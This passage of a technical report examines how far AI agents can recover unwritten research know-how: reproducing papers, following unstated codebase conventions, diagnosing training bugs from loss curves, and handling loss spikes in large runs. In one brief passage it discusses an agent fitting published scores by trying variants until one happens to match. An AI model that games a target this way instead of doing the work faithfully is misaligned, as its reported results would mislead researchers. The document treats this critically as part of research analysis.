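- $R_3$ adds similar papers from across the field, with their code and the feedback from reproducing them.

Writing $R \vdash \phi$ for "the agent can determine decision $\phi$ from resources $R$", they define tacit knowledge as

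$$K = \{\phi \in \Phi : R_0 \nvdash \phi \ \text{ and } \ R_3 \vdash \phi\}$$

A paper about recommending films may not state how many unwatched films were paired with each watched one during training. Li and colleagues call this missing knowledge relational if the agent finds the number in a cited paper's code, somatic if it can settle the number only by running the code, and collective if it has to compare many similar projects.

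The definition has an advantage over looser talk of know-how because it always refers to a particular agent with particular resources. It therefore meets Soler and Zwart's demand that writers say for whom knowledge is tacit. A better agent might work out from the paper what a weaker one could only find by experiment.

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommendation, time series and graphs (networks of linked items). If the official code scores $a$ and the agent's code scores $b$, the performance gap is $|a-b|/\max(a,b)$. Code that doesn't run scores zero, so its gap is 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was about 10%, compared with about 35% for the best competing system using the same language model. The researchers then tested PaperRepro with one component removed at a time in two of the three fields.

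| Version of the system | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without analysis of related papers' code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without lessons from the wider field | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selection of the most relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without execution feedback | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Execution feedback clearly mattered most, but it is hard to say how much of the 50% gap reflects missing know-how. The gap would also be 50% if half the programs had crashed and the other half had matched the official results perfectly. A program can crash because of an ordinary typing error, which doesn't take tacit knowledge to correct.

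After each run, the feedback also included the gap between the system's score and the paper's, and the system kept revising until the gap was small enough or it ran out of attempts. An agent can close such a gap by trying variants until one happens to fit. PaperRepro was probably doing more than that, since expert reviewers rated its code 8.5 out of 10 for faithfulness and completeness, against 6.2 for the best competitor. But a researcher trying to find out why a new training run is worse than the last one has no published result to compare against.

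Another problem is that the definition counts a decision as tacit only if the agent can recover it from $R_3$, which excludes anything that no amount of papers, code and feedback would supply. Li and colleagues therefore measure how much unwritten knowledge an agent can recover, but their results cannot show that the agent can recover all of it.

The names are also misleading. Li and colleagues use "somatic", Collins's word for abilities rooted in the body, for things like the dimensions of a table of numbers, which an agent corrects after reading an error message. "Collective" is doubtful too. The system wrote down its lessons from the wider field as explicit rules, such as keeping data on the right processor and simplifying a model's design, and other language models then used them successfully. Either these rules are not what Collins meant by collective knowledge, or a machine can acquire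 such knowledge without taking part in a community. The experiment doesn't show which.

### A correction that the agents had already read

In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce astronomy studies from the papers and public data. For 11 of 13 papers from *Nature*, the agents had to make at least one choice that the paper did not settle. Agents can also miss information that a paper does contain.

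The researchers looked most closely at another paper, by Rix and colleagues in 2022, on old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The paper gave the spread of these stars as about 2.7 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). The agents confirmed that the stars cluster towards the centre but could not reproduce that figure. When they followed the stated selection rule, they found nearly 30,000 stars, while the original analysis had used 18,000 to 20,000.

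Wang and colleagues then specified three ways of choosing the stars, two ways of treating the region near the galactic plane, and two ways of treating a known error in the distance measurements, for a total of $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ analyses. All twelve ran successfully and gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, including one of about 2.70.

The distance error shows why such a choice matters. Astronomers infer a star's distance from its parallax, the tiny shift in its apparent position as the Earth moves round the Sun. With the parallax $p$ in thousandths of an arcsecond, the distance in kiloparsecs is roughly

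$$d = \frac{1}{p}$$

Rix and colleagues included a parallax correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds in their paper. For a star with a measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds, adding this correction reduces the estimated distance from 8 kiloparsecs to about 6.9. The agents had read the paper's correction, but they did not connect it with their later calculation until they saw from the twelve results how much difference it made. An experienced astronomer would probably have made the connection at once.

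Unlike PaperRepro, these agents did not use the published value as a target. The match is still weak evidence that they found the original method. Twelve answers spaced evenly over that range would be about 0.12 apart, so any value in the range would be within about 0.06 of one of them. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that a matching number does not validate the reasoning behind it.

The finding about the correction rests on one quantity in one paper. Some of the gaps in the *Nature* papers may come from faulty text extraction, as when $1024^3$ became "1,0243". Wang and colleagues left placeholders where the names and settings of their language models should be, so readers can't tell from the paper how capable the agents were.

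### Contracts that nobody wrote down

Software projects also have unwritten rules. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, studied coding agents on KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks from 25 real projects. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of the tasks. When the researchers gave it all the existing code that the correct solution depended on, so it didn't have to find the right files, the success rate rose only to about 23%.

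In one task, the agent had to set up a system that searches documents and passes the relevant ones to a language model. Such a system converts questions and documents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looks for documents whose embeddings are close to the question's. Another part of the project's code put each question into a fixed template before converting it. The documents needed the same template to make their embeddings comparable to those of the questions, but nothing in the project stated this. The agent converted the documents without the template, and the code ran without an error but searched less accurately.

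The agent missed a second rule in the same task, which was to enter its language model in a shared directory. Other parts of the project used that directory to select a model, and when the entry was missing, they used a default model without warning. The agent's program looked finished but failed every test.

Jiang and colleagues report that the agent never looked for information about either rule and gave no sign in its written reasoning that it suspected a gap. They conclude that an agent that lacks such knowledge does not realize it.

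Their system, also called PRAXIS, therefore gives agents notes automatically. To produce the notes, an agent practises by rewriting existing functions whose contents the researchers have removed. The system compares the new version's outputs with the original's, and the agent revises its code and records what it learned from the differences. The notes appear when an agent later opens related code.

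| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Agent without PRAXIS | 19.1% |
| Full PRAXIS | 32.1% |
| Notes from reading the code, without practice | 27.5% |
| Notes retrieved by a search, not shown automatically | 28.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 131 tasks. If that is the total, automatic delivery gained about five tasks over search, which is a small difference to base a theory on. Having the notes seems to have mattered more than how they were delivered. The benefit also varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 rose from 16% to 43%, while Qwen3.6-Plus rose only from 26% to 27%.

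The template was visible in the code that handled questions, and a careful reader could have inferred that documents needed it too, so Jiang and colleagues go too far when they write that such knowledge exists only in developers' minds. The practice stage also needs a correct original to compare against, much as PaperRepro needed a published score. It can teach an agent the conventions of an existing project, but no such original exists when the agent writes the first version of a new method.

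### Why the agent's questions are not enough

Letting an agent ask questions can help with a thin task description, but only if the agent notices that something is missing. Raff's results seem to support letting agents ask, since he usually succeeded when an author answered him. But Raff could see that his numbers did not match the paper, and the laser builders could see that they had no beam. They knew from these failures that something was missing, and often roughly where to look. The agent that left out the template and the astronomy agents had no such failure to alert them, because the code worked and all twelve analyses ran.

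If a task depends on ten unwritten conventions and the agent notices only two of them, telling it to ask whenever it is unsure can supply at most those two. Making the agent more willing to ask does not help with the other eight, because it is not unsure about them. This is another case of mismatched salience, except that a visitor to a laboratory could still notice a short wire or a greasy thread without knowing to ask about it.

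The evidence for this is suggestive but not yet strong. Jiang and colleagues describe one task in detail and generalize from their reading of other failures. Their agent could search the project but had no developer to ask, so they did not measure how often it would have asked questions or how useful those questions would have been. A more capable model may notice more.

A researcher can ask the agent to list every choice it made that the description did not settle, instead of relying on it to have doubts. She might recognize "I converted the documents without a template" as a mistake even if she would never have thought to mention the template beforehand. Checking the list takes time, and the agent can list only the choices it knows it made. An agent that wrote PPO in PyTorch and left Adam's constant at its default would have no reason to list it.

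## Reading a loss curve

A mistake in a training run often produces no error message. The loss falls, the run finishes, and the model is slightly worse than it should be. Researchers therefore watch the loss curve for signs that something is wrong. OpenAI staff who trained GPT-4.5 said in an April 2025 discussion that they did "a lot of watching loss curves", according to *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated quotations.

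### What a trainer looks for

Before training, a language model assigns roughly equal probability to each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary, so the loss should start near $\ln V$, which is about 10.8 for 50,000 tokens. A much higher value suggests badly scaled initial weights. If the loss soon falls far below what earlier runs reached, the program may be giving the model access to the token it is supposed to predict. After that, the trainer watches several features of the curve, each with more than one possible cause.

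| What the trainer sees | Faults that can cause it | Harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| The loss falls slowly at first | Learning rate too low, badly scaled initial weights | A long warm-up, during which the program raises the learning rate gradually |
| The curve is noisier than usual | Poor shuffling, learning rate too high | Smaller batches, more varied text |
| The loss reaches a plateau | Learning rate too high or too low, part of the model not updating | The model is near the limit for its size |
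| Loss on held-out text is well above training loss | The model is memorizing repeated text | The held-out text is harder |
| The gradient grows | Approaching instability, corrupted data | A planned change in the data |

Held-out text is text that the team keeps out of training. A gap between training loss and held-out loss helps detect memorization, but many bugs make the model worse on both kinds of text, which leaves no gap. Memorization can also go undetected. One OpenAI staff member pointed out that if the held-out text is too similar to the training data, a change that helps the model memorize will seem to make it smarter. OpenAI used its own internal code as held-out text because it knew the code was not public.

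The length of the gradient vector $\nabla L$ can grow before the loss changes unusually, so it is a useful early warning of a loss spike.

A trainer can try to separate the possible causes with a small experiment. If the loss has plateaued, she can restart from a checkpoint with half the learning rate. But lowering the learning rate usually reduces the loss somewhat even in a healthy run, so she also needs to know how large a drop to expect.

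Noise is easier to calculate. Suppose the loss varies between sequences (the fixed-length pieces of text in a batch) with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If a batch contains $n$ independent sequences, its average loss has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.4$ and $n = 512$, the standard deviation is about 0.018. If the sequences come in groups of 16 from the same file, and the sequences in each group are equally hard to predict, the batch has only 32 independent parts. The standard deviation then rises to 0.07, so the curve is four times as noisy.

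A similar problem appears in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of training the language model SmolLM3. The team replaced the program that feeds text to the model and noticed that the loss curve looked noisier. The noise reminded them of a bug from a few years earlier, in which their code had shuffled the documents but not the sequences inside a batch. They checked the new program and found it read each document's sequences in order, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a batch. Reshuffling the data took about an hour.

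An agent could have computed that the noise had increased, and it might have suspected the shuffling, a well-known cause. The team went straight to the shuffling because of a specific memory. People probably learn such associations more easily from examples than from descriptions. Hugging Face quotes the engineer Stas Bekman, who compares loss plots to heartbeat patterns, some good, some bad and some that should worry you.

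### A gap of 0.04

Trainers also compare the loss with the value they expected. They can calculate an expected value from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many models of different sizes. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published this one in their work on a model called Chinchilla:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. For a model with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the formula gives

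$$L \approx 1.69 + 0.244 + 0.179 \approx 2.11$$

Suppose the log shows 2.15. On a plot 900 pixels tall that covers losses from 11 down to 2, that is about four pixels from the formula's prediction. But solving the formula for $D$ at a loss of 2.15 gives about 0.51 trillion tokens, so the run took a trillion tokens to reach a loss that the formula predicts after about half as many.

Such a small gap can matter this much because most of the loss is $E$, which training cannot remove. The gap is less than 2% of the total loss but about 9% of the part above $E$.

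We can also keep the trillion tokens and solve for $N$, which gives about 2 billion parameters. A loss of 2.15 is therefore equally consistent with a fault that wastes half the data and one that wastes a third of the model, so the trainer can't tell from that loss alone which to look for.

There may also be no fault. Other researchers have disputed the Chinchilla fit, and its constants would not carry over exactly to other text or another tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If $E$ were 1.73 instead of 1.69, the run would be almost exactly on target. The formula also describes complete runs, in which the learning rate falls by the end. SmolLM3's learning rate fell only in the last of its three main stages, after about 10 trillion tokens, so its loss after the first trillion should have been higher than the formula's value for a complete run of that length. The calculation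 is only an illustration, and a team relying on such a formula would fit it to its own smaller runs.

Random variation makes the decision harder. In the example at the start of the report, identical runs often ended with losses 0.01 apart. By the Chinchilla formula, a fault that raised the loss by even that much would be equivalent to losing about 18% of the tokens, but one run would not be enough to distinguish it from chance.

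An agent can do all of this arithmetic if the task description includes the formula. The harder part is deciding whether a gap of 0.04 indicates a bug and, if so, where to look for it. The researcher can write down some of the factors in that decision, such as how much identical runs vary, what has changed since the last good run, and how much a day's delay would matter. She may find it much harder to explain why she would check the data before the optimizer.

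### The seed bug in SmolLM3

Hugging Face, which publishes open models and datasets, trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. The run used 384 graphics processors for nearly a month. The logs showed no sign of a problem for the first two days.

About 1 trillion tokens into training, the team compared SmolLM3's test scores with those of SmolLM2, an earlier model with 1.7 billion parameters, at the same point. SmolLM3 was larger and had better data, but it scored worse. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but more slowly than the team expected.

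Hugging Face says that the loss curve "looked fine" and that the lagging test scores revealed the bug. The two models had different tokenizers, so their test scores were directly comparable but their losses per token were not. By the Chinchilla formula, a 3-billion-parameter model's loss should be only about 0.05 lower than a 1.7-billion-parameter model's at this point in training, so a bug could cancel the whole benefit of the larger model and still be hard to see on the curve.

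The team had already tested each change to the model's design and data, so they suspected the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which splits the weights of each layer across several processors. SmolLM2 had fitted on one processor, but SmolLM3 needed two.

To test this, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the SmolLM3 recipe, with and without tensor parallelism. The model trained with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower test scores. The team then compared the weights and found that the software gave every processor in a group the same random seed, so the parts of a layer had correlated starting values when they should have been independent. They fixed this by adding each processor's number within its group to the seed, so that a seed of 42, for example, became 42 on one processor and 43 on the other.

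The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores. Runs with and without tensor parallelism then matched. As a further check, the team trained 3-billion-parameter models with the old and new recipes. As expected, the larger SmolLM2 beat the original, and SmolLM3 beat both.

They then had to decide whether to discard two days of training on 384 processors. They concluded that the faulty model would probably perform about as well as SmolLM2 while costing almost twice as much to train, so they started again.

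The team had not suspected tensor parallelism earlier because they had used it in their 3-billion-parameter experiments and the results had made sense. But all of those experiments had the bug, so comparing them with each other could not reveal it. The team could see the problem in the loss once they had a run without the bug for comparison.

Much of what the team used could go into a task description. They had SmolLM2's checkpoints, a record of the changes they had tested, and a short list of the differences that remained. An agent with the same material might have found the bug too. It would still have had to judge that slow improvement was a reason to investigate, even though every measure was moving in the right direction.

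The team wrote this account after they knew the answer, so it probably makes the search look tidier than it was. Hugging Face itself complains that published reports make every decision look obvious in hindsight.

The playbook also describes a case where the team's intuition was wrong. Processing speed collapsed within hours of the first launch, and both the larger dataset and the longer planned run contributed. The dataset had pushed a shared storage system to its limit, and the data-loading program was building a huge index that grew with the number of training steps. The team had thought that neither change should matter and had suspected the hardware.

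The team found the index problem by elimination. They could reproduce the slowdowns on any single machine, which ruled out a faulty one. They then cut the planned number of steps from about 3 million to 32,000, and the slowdowns shrank. An agent could follow the same method without the team's instincts, as long as it had permission to run the experiments.

### The summation bug in GPT-4.5

The team that trained GPT-4.5 had several seemingly unrelated problems at once. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automatic summary of OpenAI's April 2025 discussion, the team voted on the likely causes, and the real one received the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in a simple PyTorch summation function, which Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies as torch.sum.

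A bug in PyTorch's summation must have seemed unlikely, because the operation is so basic and so many people use PyTorch. But OpenAI mostly ran its own GPU programs and used PyTorch's functions only for some unusual cases. An engineer reading the code noticed that the run was reaching a part that most users probably never reach. Fixing one line there made all of the seemingly separate problems disappear, which is good evidence that they had a common cause, even though nobody had traced each one back to the summation.

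What the team first noticed is less clear. One speaker, apparently discussing the same bug, described a crash that happened once every hundred or every thousand steps and was "very easy to dismiss". Weights & Biases instead describes silent errors in the results. The shape of the loss curve doesn't lead anyone to the bug in either account.

The vote suggests that experienced people can be poor at ranking possible causes. An agent given the team's ranking in its task description would have started in the wrong place. But people are more likely to tell stories about bugs that surprised them than about ones they guessed correctly, so we can't tell from this case how often such rankings are wrong. The engineer succeeded by reading code that others had no reason to suspect, and agents can do a lot of that with little effort.

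OpenAI's staff also said that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine "probably about half the time". One of them added that if it were less than half, they wouldn't be looking closely enough. This makes sense if checking is much cheaper than missing a bug. If a check costs $c$ and a missed bug costs $m$, the check is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of a bug satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{m}$$

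If a check takes one day and the bug would ruin a 25-day run, the team should investigate whenever the probability of a bug is above 4%. By this standard, a team whose alarms are wrong half the time may still be ignoring some warnings it should check. A researcher can easily tell an agent how long a check takes and how much time a bug would waste, but estimating the probability from a noisy curve is difficult. Another member of the OpenAI team compared this to "reading tea leaves".

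### Testing agents on diagnosis

Two projects from 2025 try to automate parts of fault-finding in large training runs. *L4* (2025) studied reports of 428 failures on a company's training platform between May 2023 and April 2024. Hardware faults and users' mistakes were the main causes, and engineers relied heavily on logs to find them. The paper's system, also called L4, looks for patterns across jobs, across machines and over time to pick out the log messages, machines, stages and training steps that point to the cause. It was better than existing methods at finding the relevant messages and the faulty machines.

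*SIGMA* (2025) describes a system in which a language-model agent proposes a general explanation, such as a network problem, and the system turns it into Python code that checks measurements from the cluster. The agent uses the results to guide its next guess. The checks rely on the observations that healthy machines training a model together should have similar measurements, because they work in step, and that each machine's measurements should resemble those from its earlier healthy runs of the same work.

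These comparisons replace some of an engineer's sense that something looks odd with rules a program can apply. But they probably would not have revealed the SmolLM3 bug. Every group of processors had the same fault, so no machine would have stood out. The earlier 3-billion-parameter runs had it too, so they would have been a misleading baseline.

Finding a faulty machine is also only weak evidence that an agent could judge whether a loss of 2.15 is too high, because the tasks are different. To test that judgment directly, researchers could plant faults in small training runs and give an agent the logs, settings and code. They would need faults that the agent could not have read about. The SmolLM3 bug, for example, has been public since October 2025, so an agent might remember the answer instead of working it out.

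The test would also need plenty of healthy runs, including some with alarming curves. Suppose 10 runs out of 100 contain a bug, and an agent flags 9 of them but also flags 18 of the 90 healthy runs. A test on the faulty runs alone would give it a score of 90%, but only a third of its flags are correct, and a team that investigated every one would waste a lot of time.

Some of the planted faults should produce almost the same curve, so the agent has to run an experiment to tell them apart. The researchers could give it a fixed amount of computing time and score separately whether it notices a problem, whether it chooses an experiment that can distinguish the possible causes, and whether it identifies the correct cause. Otherwise, an agent that always guesses the most common bug could appear to be good at diagnosis.

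To learn how much of the skill is tacit, the researchers could give the same material to experienced trainers from the team that built the system and to equally experienced trainers from elsewhere. If the outsiders did much better than the agent, the agent would probably lack some general skill at diagnosis. If only the team members did better, the agent would lack knowledge about that particular system. The researchers could then give the agent the team's notes and earlier runs, and measure how much the gap between the agent and the team narrowed.

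## Handling unstable training runs

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss during training. Anyone can see a large spike, unlike SmolLM3's seed bug, which left the loss curve looking normal. Deciding how to respond to a spike is harder. In 2022, the people training the largest models could often rescue a run without knowing why the fix worked. Researchers have since explained some of these failures and written programs that prevent or handle them.

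### What happens in a loss spike

One cause is a step that is too large for the shape of the loss. Suppose that near its lowest point the loss depends on one parameter as $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so the basic update becomes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}}$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is below 2, the parameter moves closer to the minimum. At 2.5, each step multiplies the parameter by −1.5, so it lands on the other side of the minimum, further away than before, and the loss more than doubles.

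In a real model the curvature changes as the parameters move, so the jumps may end somewhere flatter. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two parameters and a learning rate of 0.95. At that rate, steps are stable only where the curvature is below $2/0.95$, or about 2.11. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and then the parameters settle where the curvature is 2.01.

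Adam divides the average gradient $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$, so it can also take steps that are too large when $v$ is out of date. *COPUS* (2026) attributes the spikes that follow an increase in batch size to this lag. The learning rate rises at once, while $v$ still reflects the earlier gradients.

A sudden growth in the gradient has a similar effect. Suppose a gradient that was steady at 1 jumps to 10 and stays there. Ten steps later, with the usual averaging constant of 0.9, $m$ is about 6.9. If $\beta_2$, the averaging constant for $v$, is 0.999, $\sqrt{v}$ has reached only 1.4, so the steps are almost five times their normal size. If $\beta_2$ is 0.95, $\sqrt{v}$ is 6.4 and the steps are nearly normal. A low $\beta_2$ was one of two changes that prevented spikes in the chemistry models of *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025).

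An operator who sees a spike can do several things, alone or in combination.

| Choice | Reason to choose it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The loss may fall again within a few steps | Wasted training if it does not |
| Lower the learning rate | The steps may be too large | Slower learning afterwards |
| Restart from a checkpoint | The model was healthy before the spike | Repeating the discarded steps |
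| Skip data | A particular batch may have set off the spike | The model misses that text unless someone puts it back |

Waiting out a loss spike is sometimes the right response. In the biological models of *BioMatrix* (2026), the loss recovered from every spike within a few steps. *BioMatrix* compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found no meaningful damage. But in the chemistry models, the loss did not recover after a spike, and an uncorrected run would have continued without converging.

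*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, distinguishes narrow loss spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push test scores close to random guessing. The two are easy to tell apart afterwards, but the operator has to decide how to respond while the loss is still high.

### OPT and PaLM in 2022

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 graphics processors and released the team's logbook with the model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. To restart, the team paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint.

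The loss also diverged several times for reasons unrelated to broken machines. The team got the run going again by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but they had to choose which one. They noticed that divergence tended to coincide with two other signals, one of which was a sharp increase in the size of the final layer's activations (the numbers a layer passes on).

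The other signal was the factor used to scale the loss. OPT stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, and very small gradients round to zero in that format. To prevent this, the program multiplied the loss by the factor before computing the gradients and divided the gradients by it afterwards. It lowered the factor whenever the gradients grew too large to represent. When the loss diverged, the factor fell sharply towards zero. The team chose checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink. Nobody could check the second condition from the checkpoint alone, because it depended on what happened afterwards.

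They also tightened gradient clipping early in training. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit $c$:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Lowering $c$ from 1.0 to 0.3, which shrinks a gradient of length 2 to 15% of its size instead of half, helped. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent did not help, because progress soon stalled, and the team switched back. Resetting the scaling factor rescued the run after some divergences but not others. Zhang and colleagues report what they tried and what happened, but they explain little about why a remedy worked one time and failed another.

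*COPUS* counts roughly 20 spikes in the training of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the PaLM team dealt with them. The team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, including those the model had seen just before and during the spike, and the spike did not return.

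The PaLM team later fed the skipped batches to the model to test whether bad data had caused the spike, and no spike occurred. The batches alone were therefore not the cause. That leaves some combination of those batches with the state of the run when it first spiked, meaning the parameters and Adam's running averages. The check does not show which part of the state mattered, or whether disturbing the run in some other way would have worked as well as skipping data.

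The PaLM method fits in one sentence of a task description, and an agent could follow it, so it was not tacit in the way that judging the grease on a sapphire was. But nobody could derive how far to rewind (100 steps) or how many batches to skip (200 to 500), so someone with a different model had no way to know how to adjust those numbers.

### Blaming Adam

Molybog and colleagues tried to explain the PaLM spikes by reproducing them at Meta with different hardware, code and data. Their 546-billion-parameter model had prominent spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models showed no explosive divergence. The largest model recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps, without anyone skipping data.

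Molybog and colleagues theorize that Adam works well only while gradients from successive steps are roughly independent. Suppose a parameter's gradient is +1 or −1 at random. The values partly cancel in the average $m$, whose size is typically $\sqrt{0.1/1.9}$, or about 0.23, while $\sqrt{v}$ is 1. If the gradient keeps the same sign for long enough, $m$ also reaches 1, so the steps are more than four times as large. When this happens to many parameters together, the whole model takes a large step. They argue that the direction of such a step is almost unrelated to the direction that reduces the loss.

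The theory predicts that in healthy training the updates across a layer should form a bell-shaped distribution, and they did. The theory is still unproven, and the researchers wrote that confirming that Adam causes the instability would require training a comparable model with a different algorithm. OPT's failed switch to plain gradient descent suggests that this would be hard, since the alternative may not train the model well enough for a fair comparison.

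The cause of the spikes in large training runs is still unsettled. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists as an open problem whether they come from the overshooting in its small example or from one of two other mechanisms.

### Two failures reproduced in small models

Few laboratories can afford to experiment on a model the size of PaLM. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that small models fail in two of the same ways as large ones when trained at a high enough learning rate.

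The first failure is in attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each token should draw on the others. Each attention layer has several heads, which do this separately. A head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the token doing the looking and a key vector $k_j$ for each token it could draw on. Their match is the attention logit

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax turns the logits into weights that sum to 1. If two tokens have logits that differ by 1, they get 73% and 27% of the weight. If the logits differ by 10, one token gets 99.995%, and small changes to the parameters barely alter that. The layer then has little chance to learn a different pattern.

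Because the logit multiplies a query by a key, doubling the weights that produce both makes it four times as large. In the experiments, every model whose largest logit passed 10,000 diverged. The remedy is to normalize queries and keys before multiplying them:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\text{LN}(q_i) \cdot \text{LN}(k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Layer normalization (LN) subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives a $d$-dimensional vector a length of $\sqrt{d}$. The attention logit then cannot exceed $\sqrt{d}$, or about 11 when $d = 128$, although a learned scaling factor in LN can raise this limit. With query-key normalization, the small models trained stably across a thousandfold range of learning rates.

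Dehghani and colleagues had proposed the remedy for a vision model with 22 billion parameters. According to Wortsman and colleagues, the remedy drew on an investigation by Gilmer and colleagues that was still unpublished, so for a time outsiders could not read the research behind it.

The second failure is in the model's output. The model gives each possible next token a logit $y_i$ and converts it to a probability:

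$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$$

Subtracting 100 from every $y_i$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop the logits from drifting together. In the failing models, they became very negative late in training. The PaLM team had already proposed a penalty, known as z-loss, that keeps $\log Z$ near zero:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + 10^{-4}\,(\log Z)^2$$

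The penalty is a negligible 0.0001 when $\log Z$ is 1, but it rises to 1 when $\log Z$ is −100, a large addition to a loss of 2 or 3. The penalty fixed the problem in the small models too. The PaLM team had an explicit remedy for one instability while it was skipping batches to get past another it could not explain.

Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure. They measured the largest attention logit in models of increasing size, fitted a curve, and concluded that it would exceed 10,000 in a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.01 without query-key normalization. When they trained that model, it diverged, and the logit was close to the size they had predicted. This is only one prediction about a failure they already understood, but OPT's operators could not have made it from a list of things that had worked.

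The study also found a poorly documented problem. Gradients shrink as models grow, and in the largest models they approached $10^{-8}$, the default value of the constant $\epsilon$ in Adam. When gradients are that small, the constant makes Adam's steps too small. Lowering it to $10^{-15}$ improved a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, lists an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-20}$ without giving a reason. The 2023 result suggests one, but someone unaware of it might restore the default when tidying the settings file.

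Wortsman and colleagues, however, studied slow divergence, and they state that the two failures they studied are not the fast spikes seen in runs like PaLM's. They did not explain why skipping batches had worked.

### QK-Clip

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. Its developers trained it with an optimizer called Muon because, in their earlier tests, models learned more from the same amount of text with Muon than with Adam (*Kimi K2*, 2025). But attention logits exploded more often with Muon. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the logits quickly passed 1,000.

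Query-key normalization did not fit the model's attention design, which saves memory by never fully computing the keys during inference. Another existing remedy caps the logits, but the products of queries and keys can still grow before the cap applies. The team therefore shrank the weights that produce the queries and keys.

QK-Clip runs after each optimizer step. For each attention head, the program takes the largest logit in the current batch, $S_{\max}$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If $S_{\max}$ is larger, the program computes

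$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}$$

and multiplies the query weights and the key weights by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ each. Kimi K2 used a threshold of 100. If a head's largest logit is 400, then $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\sqrt{\gamma} = 0.5$, so the program halves both sets of weights. The same query and key would now give a logit of $400 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 100$.

All heads share the part of the keys that carries information about word order, so shrinking it for one head would affect the others. The program leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query weights by the full 0.25. It also clips only the heads that exceed the threshold, because the team found that few do.

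The team trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. They published the unsmoothed loss for each step, omitting only the very beginning. The largest logits soon hit the cap of 100, then declined to a stable range after about 30% of training, without anyone adjusting the cap.

This is strong evidence that the recipe as a whole was stable, but weaker evidence about QK-Clip itself, because nobody trained the full model without it. The trial model shows that the logits would probably have exploded, but not how many spikes would have followed.

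QK-Clip needs only a few lines of code, and an agent could add it from the published description without having seen an unstable run. Better understanding and turnkey packaging, two of the ways a difficult procedure becomes routine, both contributed here. An optimizer that controls this one failure automatically arrived about three years after OPT's hand-chosen restarts.

### Automating the restart

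Teams also automated the operator's response to spikes they could not explain. *K2-V2* (2025) flags any point where the loss has a standardized deviation above 5 from its median over a window of about 1% of the run. Most flagged spikes came in the first 40% of training. The program described in *Every FLOP Counts* skips the update when it detects a spike, randomly mixes the data back into later batches, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists.

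A remedy can be automated without treating the cause of the instability. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers automatically skipped every batch whose loss was more than 7 standard deviations from the recent average and restored the optimizer's earlier state, but more spikes followed. The researchers concluded that the instability lay in the parameters and optimizer state. This fits the PaLM team's check on the skipped data, although that team had found that skipping worked.

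Sometimes the data causes the instability. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to text with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated throughout a sequence. An operator or an agent can easily check for this by reading the batch.

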